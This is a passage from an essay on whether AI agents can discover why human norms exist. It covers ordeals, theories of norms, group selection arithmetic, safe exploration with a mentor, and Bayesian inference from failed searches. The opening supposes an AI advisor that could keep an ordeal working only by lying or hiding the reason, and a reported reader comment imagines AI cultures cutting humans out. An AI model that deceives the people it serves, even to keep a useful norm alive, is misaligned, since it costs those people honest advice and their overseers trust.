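If this account of ordeals is correct, an AI agent that worked it out while people still held them could help to run one, since the priests who cooled the iron must have understood part of the mechanism. It would be useless as a defendant, because it would know that guilt makes no difference to the iron. The hardest role would be advising the accused. If a guilty client asked whether the iron would burn him, a truthful answer would let him go free, and as the answer spread, the ordeal would no longer separate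 the guilty from the innocent. If the agent replied that God would expose him, it would be lying. It could refuse to answer, but people would soon become suspicious if it answered every other legal question.

An outsider can therefore discover what an ordeal is for, but the ordeal stops working if the participants know this too. This complicates the hope that capable agents will keep valuable norms for the right reasons, because in this case an agent could keep the norm only by hiding the reason from everyone else.

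An honest agent would do better to look for a substitute that still works when people understand it. The guilty must expect to fail and the innocent must expect to pass, but those expectations could be true. A reliable DNA test sorts people in the same way, and a guilty suspect who understands how it works has more reason to confess. A medieval court had no such test, so an agent advising it might have had to choose between honesty and the only test available.

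### The theory of appropriateness

Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and his colleagues have developed a theory in which conventions and silly rules are much closer to typical norms than they may seem.

Leibo and colleagues suppose that a person's brain contains something like a language model, which completes patterns based on earlier examples. On this theory, people in ordinary life decide what to do by asking themselves what someone like them would do in this kind of situation, rather than by adding up costs and benefits. They draw most of the answer from other people's past behaviour.

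A sanction is an expression of approval or disapproval. Disapproval makes the behaviour less likely to come to mind as the thing to do, both for the offender and for anyone who hears the disapproval. When someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the friend learns what people expect of prime ministers, even though the prime minister doesn't hear the remark. On this theory, behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it among strangers throughout a large group. People could have come to disapprove of almost anything, so the content of norms is largely arbitrary.

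In their 2026 paper, Leibo and colleagues apply this to reasoning itself. Some communities teach and enforce a procedure of listing the options, predicting their consequences and choosing the one with the highest expected value. Economists reject a paper that violates the axioms of expected utility, and a manager who decides without a cost-benefit analysis may be in trouble with her superiors. Other communities have other standards. Most of the Hadza bow makers whom Harris and colleagues interviewed justified their designs with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". Leibo and colleagues think such answers are to be expected from experts who apply a body of cultural knowledge, and are hard to explain if the bow makers were reasoning from an accurate model of the bow.

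This theory challenges both sides of the debate. An agent that claims to have found a norm's rationale has to use some standard for what counts as a good reason, and it inherited that standard too. If the standard is only what one community enforces, an agent that declares a norm transparent has met the standard of economists or toxicologists, which a Hadza elder need not accept. Defenders of undiscoverable value face a stronger version of Elster's objection, because precedent and sanctions can sustain almost any norm, whether or not it has a hidden benefit.

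Leibo and colleagues accept that a norm can begin arbitrarily and still do something useful, and give the example of religious food rules that happened to protect people from disease. A norm's form can also be arbitrary while its function is not, as with the Balinese planting date. An agent can discover such a function by asking what would happen without the norm, however the norm began.

Nor does it follow that all standards of reasoning answer that question equally well. A family that eats half-processed manioc for twenty years will fall ill whether or not its community accepts toxicology as a reason. Leibo and colleagues allow that some communities, including scientific ones, have standards that rely on feedback from the physical world. An agent needs those standards to predict what happens when people drop a norm. The challenge is stronger when the agent has to evaluate the result, because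 weighing illness against hours of work in a cost-benefit analysis is one community's custom for settling such matters.

The theory is still fairly speculative. Leibo and colleagues argue that it is simpler than theories of rational choice because it explains the same behaviour without assuming that people maximise anything. But it makes the very large assumption that the mind has already been trained on an entire culture, and they say it explains less about how culture began. The theory can explain calculating behaviour by saying that people learned to calculate, and customary behaviour by saying that they learned the custom, so it also needs to predict which of the two they will do. One of its conjectures is that newcomers adopt a group's existing norms, mainly by observing sanctions, though in NormGym current models learned little from seeing others punished.

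### Hadfield's case for reading norms

An agent joining a community could not have derived the community's silly rules from general principles. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar who worked on both studies of silly rules, draws a broader lesson from this in *Alignment is social* (2025). She argues that developers should stop trying to give AI systems a fixed list of norms and values and instead build systems with what she calls normative competence, a general ability to perceive and predict what a community treats as acceptable.

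Hadfield says that any person dropped into an unfamiliar community could work out its norms by watching. A newcomer might guess that there is a rule about sharing food, because almost any group would benefit from one, but could not guess a rule with arbitrary content. The newcomer should therefore watch what people punish and which authority they consult first, such as a group of elders or a court. Knowing the authority helps the newcomer predict how people will treat a new case. Hadfield's laboratory was testing whether AI agents join groups more successfully when a prompt tells them to pay attention to punishment in this way.

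Her example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path after training, the robot knocks it over, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. A human worker on the same pay walks round the vase because he imagines the employer's anger and the damage to his own reputation. Leibo and colleagues would object that this picture of AI is out of date. They point out that a language model already knows that a stray phone probably belongs to somebody and a sweet wrapper probably doesn't. But knowing widely shared norms doesn't help with a rule that one workplace introduced last week.

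Norms also change after training ends. Hadfield's example is how quickly expectations about wearing masks shifted during the Covid pandemic. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* raises a similar worry about robots that learn norms from a fixed collection of texts, such as children's stories, which may contain ideas about parenting that people have since abandoned. An agent that observes current behaviour can notice such changes.

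For the same reason, Hadfield criticises the use of constitutions to train AI models. Phrases such as "due process" are deliberately general so that a constitution can last, and they mean little without courts to decide what they require in a particular case. This is a fair point about documents that state only principles. It is weaker against model specs that explain their rules, since models trained on reasons behaved better in experiments that put them in situations they had not seen. But no model in those experiments had to join a community with unfamiliar rules, which is where Hadfield expects a document to fail.

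Hadfield's approach suits conventions and silly rules very well. A newcomer to the valley who sees everyone at the Monday market learns all she needs to know about market days. The approach would also protect a manioc-eating family, because an agent that noticed the elders' disapproval would keep the two days of waiting without knowing any chemistry. But an agent can read a harmful norm just as accurately. Where custom denies boiled water to patients with a fever, a normatively competent nurse would learn to withhold it too. Hadfield says that she is trying to predict how communities behave, and that whether AI agents should help to change norms is a separate question for people to settle through their institutions. That division is reasonable, but a nurse with a thirsty patient has to decide whether to give water before the institutions have settled the question.

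A member of Hadfield's audience worried that institutions could drift away from human control as AI agents took over more of their work. Hadfield replied that agents can follow human institutions without having any say in them, and suggested using juries of ordinary citizens to judge whether an AI system's behaviour is acceptable. It would be hard to keep agents from having a say if they also did much of the enforcing. An agent that learned norms from what others punish would then be learning largely from other agents, and their mistakes about what people want could become precedents.

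In a village that used ordeals, an agent of this kind would soon learn that the accused must carry the hot iron and that neighbours treat refusal as a sign of guilt. It could take part for years without asking what the result shows about guilt, and would do so whether or not the ordeal separated the guilty from the innocent.

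## Benefits that no feasible inquiry would detect

If Leeson is right about ordeals, participants misunderstood what the ordeals did, but an economist could work it out centuries later. Defenders of undiscoverable value need stronger examples, in which no learner, however capable, could detect a norm's benefits within its feasible horizon.

The defenders can't give a real example of such a benefit, because anyone who could identify it would already have discovered it. This doesn't refute their case, although it looks suspicious. Biologists can't name the beetle species that nobody has found, but they have good reason to think there are many. The defenders can also describe an imaginary norm, stipulate its benefit, and calculate what an investigator would see.

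### A flood every 200 years

Suppose a village forbids building in the meadow by the river, because people say that ghosts live there. About once in 200 years, a flood covers the meadow and would kill anyone who lived on it. A village on the next river has the same kind of meadow but no such rule, and an agent watches it for 60 years. If the risk is the same every year, the chance that the agent sees no flood is

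(1 − 1/200)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.74.

Suppose the agent began by thinking it equally likely that the meadow floods once in 200 years and that it never floods. Sixty years without a flood should lower the probability that it ever floods only from 50% to about 43%. A careless agent will treat this weak evidence as proof that the meadow is safe and tell both villages to build there.

The agent needs about 598 years of observation to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one flood. It can collect that much data sooner by watching many villages, but only if their floods are independent.

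| Unprotected villages | Years needed for a 95% chance of seeing one disaster |
|---|---|
| One village | 598 |
| 100 villages, each on its own river | 6 |
| 100 villages on ten rivers, where everyone on a river floods together | 60 |
| 100 villages that always suffer the same disaster at the same time | 598 |

An undetected benefit can be large. If a rule prevents 100 deaths in a flood that comes once every 200 years, it saves a life every two years on average. If it saved the same number of people one at a time, the effect would probably show up in the burial records within a generation.

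But an agent can assess the risk of a flood without waiting for one. Floods leave layers of silt, so a geologist could dig in the meadow and count them, and a hydrologist could estimate the highest likely water level from the rainfall and the shape of the valley. An afternoon of digging can recover centuries of evidence. Such methods work very well for floods and other disasters that leave traces in the ground. They help much less with a custom that prevents a feud or a civil war every 200 years, because quarrels don't leave a similar record in the soil.

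### Hanson's argument from too few cultures

When everyone in the world keeps a norm, there is no group without it to compare against. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks many important norms are getting close to this point. In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, a podcast interview, he separates habits that people can vary within a culture from features that its members have to share. A worker can try a new tool, and her colleagues can copy it if it works, but nobody can try out a new law alone. Hanson's example is organ donation, presumably paid donation, since he says only Iran allows it. He argues that norms that a culture's members must share improve only when some cultures grow and others shrink or disappear.

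His evidence that this selection among cultures matters comes from biology and business. Habitats broken into small pieces, such as coral reefs and rainforests, have produced more of today's life than large continuous ones, and industries with many small firms innovate more than those with a few big ones. He didn't say how large these effects are in the interview and said he would have to check the papers. Reefs and rainforests differ from other habitats in many ways besides fragmentation, so the analogy is suggestive at best.

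Hanson pictures each culture as a point that has to stay inside a moving region where cultures thrive. Whether cultures stay there depends on how many there are, how much they wander, how fast the region moves and how much they suffer outside it. In 1700, he says, there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures of about a thousand people each. They changed slowly, and those that made mistakes suffered more from war, famine and disease. Nation-building then reduced them to perhaps one or two hundred cultures, and the world's elites now share something close to a single one. He blames the resulting "cultural drift" for falling fertility, and expects a shrinking population to nearly stop innovation.

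This argument about selection also applies to reasoning. If all the members of a culture have to share a norm, the whole culture provides roughly one observation of what the norm does. An agent comparing 150 national cultures would find that they also differ in wealth, climate, religion and history, so it would have more possible explanations than cases. Many of the cultures also copied their norms from one another, so there are fewer than 150 independent cases, and more computing power would not add any.

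Deep features of a culture, such as whether a couple lives with the husband's or the wife's family, also change very rarely. *Cultural Phylogenetics of the Tupi Language Family in Lowland South America* collects 48 estimates of how often such features change among peoples who speak Austronesian, Bantu and Indo-European languages. The median rate was 2.9 changes per 10,000 years. At that rate, a researcher who followed 100 peoples for a century could expect to see about three changes.

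Practices spread between cultures more than this argument suggests. Hanson's interviewer pointed out that a company's finance department may learn more from other finance departments than from its own engineers. Hanson accepted that different behaviours vary at different scales, and said he was mainly worried about those that people have to share on a very large scale. This restriction makes his argument more plausible but also narrower. It excludes manioc preparation, because one household can change its recipe. It also excludes some laws, because countries often adopt the same reform in different decades, so an agent can compare each country before and after. Such comparisons help detect effects that appear within ten years or so, but not those that take a century.

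*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a forum post, asks who should think drift is a problem, since selection is working as it always has if liberal cultures have few children and the Amish eventually replace them. Hanson answered in the comments that people value things about their own culture that its replacement would destroy, and that the fall of a culture as global as this one would do widespread damage. That is a sensible answer, but it means that more than survival is at stake. An agent with a complete record of which norms helped cultures survive would learn only the norms' functions, not whether they were worth keeping.

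### AI cultures as a source of cases

In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson considers whether AI could restore the missing variety. He expects selection to be much stronger among digital minds than it now is among people, because owners could copy them so quickly that wages would fall to subsistence. Variety could increase or decrease, since cheap communication would push digital minds towards one culture, while different groups might handle the transition to AI differently. He also argues that strict controls to keep AI systems aligned could stop them from forming their own cultures, which he considers a neglected downside of AI safety.

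He is more hopeful in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, because people seem more willing to let capitalism run the world of AIs than the human world. Competition might then select among AI cultures strongly enough to end the drift, unless people cherish AIs enough to shield them from the market or fear them enough to tie them to human culture.

One of Hanson's readers asked why anyone would want AI cultures to become more adaptive, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out. The same reader complained that Hanson uses "adaptive" for several different things, including a culture's ability to spread, the number of children its members have and the profit an AI makes for its owner. These can conflict, since by Hanson's account the cultures that now dominate the world have falling birth rates. Another reader doubted that poverty, disease and war would threaten digital minds, because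 a virtual world could easily prevent them.

The most serious complaint here is about the word "adaptive". A thousand AI cultures competing for profit would mostly show which norms make AIs profitable. AIs don't eat manioc or bring up children, so an agent could learn a great deal from these cultures and still not know which norms a human village needs.

### How slowly selection among groups works

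Selection among groups is also very slow. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, used records of New Guinea clans to estimate that a single group-beneficial trait would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread by this process. Turchin summarises their data in *The New Guinea Puzzle*. A clan typically dies out when it loses a war and its members scatter to relatives in other clans. The share of clans that disappeared in each 25-year generation ranged from 1.6% to 31.3% across peoples, with a median of 16.7%.

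A simplified calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose clans with a useful norm never die out, 16.7% of the clans without it do so each generation, and the survivors split to fill the gaps. The ratio of clans with the norm to clans without it then grows by a factor of

1/(1 − 0.167) ≈ 1.2

per generation. For the norm to spread from 10% of clans to 90%, this ratio has to grow 81-fold, which takes about 24 generations, or 600 years. At the lowest extinction rate it would take nearly 7,000 years. Someone who watched 50 clans for 75 years at the median rate would see the norm spread from five clans to about eight, which could easily be chance. Even this is generous, since no norm protects a clan from every defeat.

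Norms shared by a whole people would spread even more slowly. Turchin points out that New Guinea has more than a thousand languages, which suggests that entire language groups rarely die out there, even if clans often do.

The New Guinea records are also a poor guide to which norms helped because, as Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002) concede in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, they contain little information about the traits that selection might have favoured. They give a clearer example from southern Sudan, where the Nuer's bridewealth customs led to larger tribes than those of the neighbouring Dinka. Larger tribes could field larger forces, and the Nuer expanded rapidly at the Dinka's expense in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. An anthropologist later worked out the connection in detail, so a norm's benefit to the group can sometimes be discovered.

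Richerson, in *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*, reports a model in which, under plausible conditions, norms spread much faster when people copy other groups than when they spread only through the collapse of groups that lack them. But people have to notice something before they can copy it. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* contrasts radio antennas, which rival lobstermen can see on one another's boats, with good bookkeeping, which they can't see. Bookkeeping might spread only because groups without it tend to fail. A researcher who asked to see the accounts could find the difference in a day, so a benefit that rival groups don't notice may still be easy to discover.

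The slow pace of selection also weakens the defenders' case. A process that takes 600 years to spread one norm can't have tested many norms under conditions like today's. Some researchers doubt that it tested them even in the past. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* describes the philosopher Kim Sterelny's objection that people learn from many sources at once, so cultural traits lack the clear lines of descent that selection requires. The review *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* finds only weak evidence that people conform to the majority, which is one of the mechanisms that could keep groups different enough for selection to act on. If these doubts are right, fewer norms carry hidden benefits to the group, and an agent has less undiscoverable value to lose.

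### Trials that cannot be undone

Instead of waiting for selection, an agent could drop norms on purpose and see what happens. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can get from any situation to any other, so that it can recover from every mistake. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) does without that assumption and proves that a sufficiently thorough policy of this kind of experimentation ends in disaster.

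The agents in question choose actions and receive rewards between 0 and 1. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in the long run, it does as well as anything could from the position it has reached. The theorem assumes that:

1. The agent is certain to become asymptotically optimal in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, so it can't rule any of these environments out in advance.
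2. No course of action in the real environment leads to nearly maximal rewards forever. The researchers call this the "No Heaven" assumption.

It follows that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or the agent eventually becomes unable to cause it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or too restricted to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation.

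Suppose the agent has dropped a norm ten times, with poor results, and decides never to do so again. Its experience is consistent with a possible environment in which the eleventh attempt brings maximal reward forever. To be certain of doing well in that environment too, the agent has to try again, and the same argument applies after each further failure. If each attempt carries at least a 1% risk of destruction, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and at most about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

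One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing out on a lot.

Most people are content to leave such questions unsettled, and an agent can do the same if it gives up the guarantee of eventually finding the best action. The paper illustrates this with a simplified version of AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward given its beliefs. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another action gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, or possibly gives 0 forever. The agent should try the second action at the start, when it might give 1 immediately. But if it tries at step 100 and gets 0, it should be about 99% sure that the action will never give a reward, and further attempts aren't worth the lost reward. The agent is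 behaving sensibly when it stops trying, but it will then never discover the higher reward, even if the action starts to give 1 at step 101.

The theorem shows that an agent in a world with traps can't both be sure of finding every benefit and stay safe. It doesn't show that any particular norm has undiscoverable value, or how soon disaster would come. It also applies only to an agent that must treat every computable environment as possible. An agent that knows some physics can rule out an environment in which jumping off a roof leads to flight.

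Cohen and colleagues propose a safer agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more. They prove that in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. The mentor must avoid whatever disaster people are worried about, but it doesn't have to be an expert. Cohen and colleagues note that a mentor may avoid some dangerous courses of action because they are complicated and unfamiliar, without recognising the danger. The Tukanoan elders are mentors of this sort. Mentee could learn the manioc procedure from them safely, but they would never show it what happens to a family that skips the waiting.

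### Hayek's limit on explanation

A mind might also be too simple to understand the order its norms sustain. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Sensory Order* (1952) that anything that classifies objects must be more complex than those objects. He concluded that the human mind can never fully explain itself, or anything equally complex, although it can understand the general principle by which minds work.

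Counting gives a rough idea of why. Suppose a mind made of *n* switches represents a system of *m* switches. The mind has 2ⁿ possible states and the system has 2ᵐ, so the mind can assign a distinct state to each state of the system only if *n* is at least as large as *m*. If the mind also needs switches for other work, *n* must be larger than *m*. Hayek's argument is about relations between parts rather than switches, but it leads to the same kind of limit.

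A human society contains very many minds, each about as complex as that of the person trying to explain the society. No human could therefore know everything that the society's norms do. But a much larger mind could in principle represent the whole society, so Hayek's argument does not support the idea that human norms are impossible for any learner to understand.

The larger mind is still limited in what it can explain about an order it belongs to. Once an AI agent advises a village, what the villagers do depends partly on the agent. If the village had *m* switches and the agent has *n*, the village now has *m* + *n*, and the agent still has only *n*. The agent could fully explain the village as it was before the agent arrived, but not the village that takes its advice. If ten such agents advise the village, each also has nine others to explain. The norms that people and AI agents will share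 in future belong to this larger order, which includes the agents themselves.

However, a decision about a norm seldom requires a full explanation. Lansing and Kremer's model of the Balinese water temples represented each association of farmers by a planting schedule and a harvest, without modeling anyone's brain. An agent can also sometimes account for the influence of its own forecasts. Suppose it announces that a share *f* of farmers will plant early, and the share who then do so is 0.8 − 0.6*f*. If it announces 80%, only 32% plant early, but if it announces 50%, the forecast is correct even though the farmers reacted to it. The agent would have to know how farmers and other agents respond to its forecasts, but it wouldn't need to represent everything the villagers think.

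### Norms that work together

Some norms are hard to assess one at a time. Suppose one custom requires each household to store a year's grain, another requires neighbouring villages to lend grain after a bad harvest, and either is enough to prevent starvation. An agent that suspends each custom in a separate trial will find that nobody starves either time, because the other custom still provides grain. Both trials are accurate, but together they suggest that both customs are useless, and if the agent abolishes both, people will starve after the next bad harvest.

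An agent could test the customs in pairs, but the combinations multiply as they did with the steps of the Fuegian arrow, and 30 norms already form 435 pairs. An agent that asked what each custom does would get much further, because it would notice that the two customs put food in the same houses and would test that pair first. It would do less well with norms that support each other in a way nobody has described.

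Another difficulty is that societies may be what the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what happens after a million steps is to work through all of them. An agent then couldn't use a formula to calculate the effect of dropping a norm. It could still run a simulation faster than real time, but it would need to know the starting conditions, perhaps in impossible detail. This matters less if the agent only wants to predict an aggregate. Engineers can predict the pressure in a boiler very well without predicting the path of each molecule. The number of people who go hungry after a bad harvest may be similarly predictable, but the outcome of a succession dispute may depend on a single remark.

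Conditions may also change before a measurement is complete. The flood calculation assumed that the risk stayed at 1 in 200. If farming, forests and dams changed the rivers so much that old observations became useless after 30 years, an agent watching ten independent villages would have a 22% chance of seeing no flood in that time, and would then have to start again. A norm about bringing up children is harder to assess because its effects might take 60 years to appear. A study that began in 2030 would produce its results in 2090, about conditions that no longer existed. This gives the defenders only limited support, though, because if circumstances change too quickly for anyone to measure a benefit, the benefit may also disappear before anyone enjoys it.

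### Moralising gods and missing records

Historical records might reveal benefits that take centuries to appear, but only if somebody wrote down the relevant facts. Whitehouse, François, Savage, Turchin and colleagues tried to use such records in "Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history" (*Nature*, 2019). They tested the theory that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing helped small societies grow into large ones. If the theory is right, a religious norm had an enormous benefit that few believers could have known about. The researchers used a database of 414 societies from the past 10,000 years and found that such gods usually appeared after a society had become large and complex, which counted against the theory.

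Beheim and colleagues then found that the database had no information about moralising gods for around 60% of the data points, and that the analysis had treated these gaps as evidence that the gods were absent. When they handled the missing values differently, the result reversed, and the gods tended to come first. *Nature* published their critique in 2021, and the original team retracted the paper.

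Treating missing records as evidence of absence can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose a people begins to believe in a punishing god in year 0, becomes a large society in year 300 and starts to write in year 400, when the first surviving mention of the god appears. If a researcher records the belief as absent in every earlier century, it will seem to have begun 100 years after the society became large, although it actually began 300 years before.

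An agent could guard against this error by running the analysis twice, once with every gap filled in as "absent" and once as "present", and trusting the conclusion only if both runs agreed. With these data, it would have learned that it didn't know the answer. It could then look for other evidence, such as inscriptions or burial customs, but it couldn't recover prayers that nobody recorded. Members of the original team have since revisited the question with revised data and still doubt that moralising gods drove the growth of large societies.

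Even a complete record of stated norms can misrepresent what people do. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* gives the example of the Mukogodo of Kenya, who say they prefer sons but invest more in their daughters. An agent relying on a database of only stated norms would attribute the effects of investing in daughters to a preference for sons.

### Mechanisms in place of outcomes

An agent can often learn about a norm without observing what happens to people who keep it or drop it, although most of these arguments assume otherwise. A chemist in a laboratory, for example, can find the cyanide in manioc within days. She knows what cyanide does to people from poisonings that had nothing to do with manioc, so she is using outcome data that other people collected for other reasons.

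An agent that understands mechanisms can answer many of the arguments that some benefits are undetectable. A hydrologist can estimate the height of a flood that nobody alive has seen. A toxicologist doesn't need many cultures to compare, because cyanide works the same way in all of them, and can test a root instead of risking an irreversible trial on a family. Gaps in the records also matter less, since the chemistry of maize was the same in 1500. An engineer can even predict a harm with no precedent, such as the collapse of a bridge under a load that no bridge has ever carried.

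This works best for norms whose effects pass through bodies, food, water, crops or buildings, where only a few steps separate the norm from the benefit and someone can measure each step separately. If an agent is 90% sure of each step and the steps are independent, a two-step explanation such as "washing removes the cyanide, and less cyanide means less illness" is 81% likely to be right, but a ten-step one is only 35% likely.

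Testing can detect only effects that somebody has thought to look for. A test for niacin, for example, would miss the calcium in treated maize. An agent with a huge knowledge of chemistry and medicine can test for thousands of things at once, which makes it much less likely that a physical effect goes unnoticed. But it can still test only for effects that people, or the agent itself, already know how to look for.

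Mechanisms help least with norms that work through how people treat one another over generations. As with the simulated Balinese farmers, an agent can now study only the behaviour of people who grew up under the norm.

Suppose every village in a country stops work on the same day each week. An agent could find out within months how the day off affects people's sleep and output. Within a few years, it could compare a handful of villages that had given up the custom with the rest and see whether neighbours there met less often or lent each other less money. It might find that they did, but not by enough to justify losing a seventh of the working week. But the weekly meetings might also make people willing to share food with strangers in a famine, which comes once in a century. To find out, the agent would have to observe how adults who had grown up without the day off behaved during a famine.

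## What to infer when no reason is found

An agent that studied the weekly day off might find no benefit big enough to justify it. Either no such benefit exists, or the agent's search could not have found it. Before the agent advises anyone to drop the custom, it has to weigh the centuries people have kept it against a serious search that found no reason for it.

### Survival as evidence

The politician Edmund Burke, writing against the French Revolution in 1790, argued that each person's own reason is limited and that people do better to draw on the reason nations have accumulated over the ages. On this view, a custom's age counts in its favour even when nobody can explain the custom.

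Friedrich Hayek developed his account of how that capital could build up without anyone understanding it in his last major book, *The Fatal Conceit* (1988). As Perote-Peña (2025) summarises it in *F. A. Hayek’s Thinking in the Light of Evolutionary Science*, groups whose rules suited dealings with strangers prospered and left more offspring, and their rules spread through war or imitation. The imitators often did not know what the rules did for them. Hayek concluded that man is often "served better by custom than by understanding".

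This argument for keeping every norm is weaker than it sounds. Hayek also held that culture mostly advanced when some individuals broke traditional rules and their groups then prospered. If every agent deferred to every inherited norm, there would be no new variants to select from. Perote-Peña warns that Hayek's view gives inherited traditions a legitimacy that could justify conservatism in general, much as people once used Darwinism to justify eugenics.

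In *The unreasonable effectiveness of irrational intelligence*, Andrew Trask applies the case for tradition to AI. He writes that a scientific study tests a narrow claim quickly, while a tradition takes a thousand years to test a whole way of living against famine, plague, war and the raising of children. When a rationalist finds no proof that a practice works, Trask replies that "no proof is not the same as no evidence", because everyone who followed the practice and lived is some evidence for it. He thinks neural networks learn the way traditions do, because training keeps whatever improves performance, whether or not anyone can justify it. This worked where earlier attempts to build intelligence out of logical rules had failed.

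Training has a great advantage over tradition because it can adjust each of a network's internal weights separately. It measures the network's error on each batch of examples, calculates how much each weight contributed, and adjusts the weights accordingly, repeating this an enormous number of times. A society that survives a famine gets one result for all its customs together, so if ninety helped and ten did a little harm, all hundred persist.

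Trask's example of having children raises another problem. Some studies reported that parents were less happy than other people, though later work complicated this, and he thinks the traditional advice to have children anyway was better. But that advice would survive whether or not it made parents happy, because people who follow it have descendants to pass it on to. We can therefore infer a lot from its survival about its effect on births, but very little about its effect on happiness.

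### Harmful customs that last

The anthropologist Robert Edgerton argued that small societies can make their members suffer even without colonial interference. The Kirkus review of his book *Sick Societies* lists examples such as food taboos that lead to poor diets, religious beliefs that make people afraid, and initiation rites. Edgerton called customs that harm a people's well-being "maladaptations".

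His examples show that harmful customs can last, but not how common they are, because he went looking for them. Admirers of tradition likewise go looking for cases like manioc. To judge how strongly survival suggests that a norm is valuable, an agent would need to know how often valuable and worthless norms survive. If 60% of valuable norms last 500 years and 20% of worthless ones do, lasting that long triples the odds that a norm is valuable. If both kinds last equally often, survival is no evidence of value.

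In *Subjective selection and the evolution of complex culture*, Singh gives a reason to think the two rates may often be close. He argues that people adopt and pass on whatever they think is most useful for their goals, a process he calls subjective selection. Hunters can see which spear kills more deer, so spears improve. But people have historically had trouble recognising the value of washing their hands or boiling water, and they readily take up useless techniques for controlling illness and the weather.

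Shamanism is one of the main examples in *Subjective selection, super-attractors, and the origins of the cultural manifold* (Singh, 2025). A shaman is a specialist who enters an unusual state to deal with spirits and offers services such as healing and divination. Singh cites a review that reported shamanism in 29 of 33 hunter-gatherer societies. States and religious authorities have often tried to destroy it, but they usually failed or saw it return. Singh's explanation is that clients want some control over illness and other uncertain events, and choose the specialists who seem most powerful. Someone who treats survival as evidence would instead suspect a large hidden benefit. In field experiments in Mentawai, Indonesia, participants inferred that a shaman who denied himself things had supernatural powers, as Singh's explanation predicts.

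If a norm spread in this way, an agent can ask people what they think it does and then test whether it does that. By Elster's reasoning, the norm's survival is then little evidence of any benefit that nobody perceives. However, Singh offers the theory mainly for traditions found almost everywhere, and he accepts that perceived and real benefits often match in social institutions such as systems of justice. Manioc is a difficult case for his theory, because on Henrich's account nobody could see that waiting two days did any good.

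### What selection could have detected

Selection can favour a norm only if the norm affects which groups survive or which ones people copy. If that effect was big enough for selection to act on, it is hard to see why a capable learner should miss it. This makes it hard to claim, as defenders of undiscoverable value do, both that a norm's benefit can be too faint for any learner to detect and that its survival shows selection favoured it.

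The defenders can reply that selection was based on far more data than an agent has, because it worked on many groups over thousands of years and almost all the records are lost.

A standard model from population genetics makes it possible to test this reply. Suppose there are *N* clans, one of them adopts a new norm, and clans with the norm leave a fraction *s* more successors in each generation. The chance that the norm eventually spreads to every clan is about

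(1 − e⁻²ˢ)/(1 − e⁻²ᴺˢ).

With 100 clans, a useless norm still has a 1% chance of taking over by luck. The last column of the table shows how long an investigator would have to follow 100 clans, half with the norm and half without, to have an 80% chance of detecting its effect. The calculation uses the median rate at which New Guinea clans disappeared.

| Advantage per generation | Chance of taking over | Compared with a useless norm | Years of records needed |
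|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.1 times as likely | About 1.6 million |
| 3% | 5.8% | 6 times as likely | About 1,600 |
| 10% | 18% | 18 times as likely | About 120 |

If a norm's advantage is 0.1%, an investigator could not detect the benefit, but the norm was also hardly more likely to survive than by luck, so its survival is almost worthless as evidence. If the advantage is 10%, survival is strong evidence, but little more than a century of good records would also reveal the benefit. The defenders' reply works for advantages in between, such as 3%, where the norm's survival is worth taking seriously and checking the benefit directly would take 1,600 years.

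So the reply succeeds, but only for very old norms. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg 2008), a chapter on human enhancement, gives the time a beneficial gene takes to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. A gene with a 10% advantage takes about 2,300 years, and one with a 0.1% advantage takes about 230,000. By the same arithmetic, a norm with a 3% advantage that began in one clan out of 100 would need nearly 4,000 years of similar conditions to reach half the clans.

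Norms spread faster when people copy a prosperous group's whole way of life, but then people also copy customs that had nothing to do with the group's prosperity. If Hanson is right in *Cultural Network Structure* that the variety among groups has shrunk greatly over the last few centuries, a norm's survival during that time is weaker evidence that the norm is useful.

Lewens argues in *Cultural selection* that cultural selection is not needed to explain how practices become well adapted. People might have refined some practices by noticing what worked. Those practices would not support the defenders' case, since somebody discovered the benefit, even if later generations forgot it.

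### What a failed search shows

Suppose an agent gives a norm a probability *p* of being valuable before it looks for a reason, and that its search would find the reason with probability *d* if there were one. If the norm has no value, the search finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the norm is valuable after a failed search is

p(1 − d)/(p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

| Chance *d* that the search would find a real reason | Probability of value, starting from 50% | Probability of value, starting from 80% |
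|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 44% | 76% |
| 0.6 | 29% | 62% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 17% |

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows *p* or *d* for a real custom. But they show why a more capable agent will be readier to discard norms: a failed search is little evidence that there was nothing to find unless the searcher is strong. The danger is that an agent may overestimate its *d*. If it believes *d* is 0.95 when it is really 0.2, it will put the chance that the norm is valuable at 5% instead of 44%.

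An agent could easily make this mistake because its record would be misleading. Suppose researchers test it on 20 customs with known benefits and it identifies 19 of them. This suggests a *d* of about 0.95 for the kinds of benefit that researchers have found. For a benefit that no learner could find, *d* is zero by definition, so a failed search doesn't change the probability that such a benefit exists. That probability then depends entirely on *p*, and therefore on how strong the norm's survival is as evidence.

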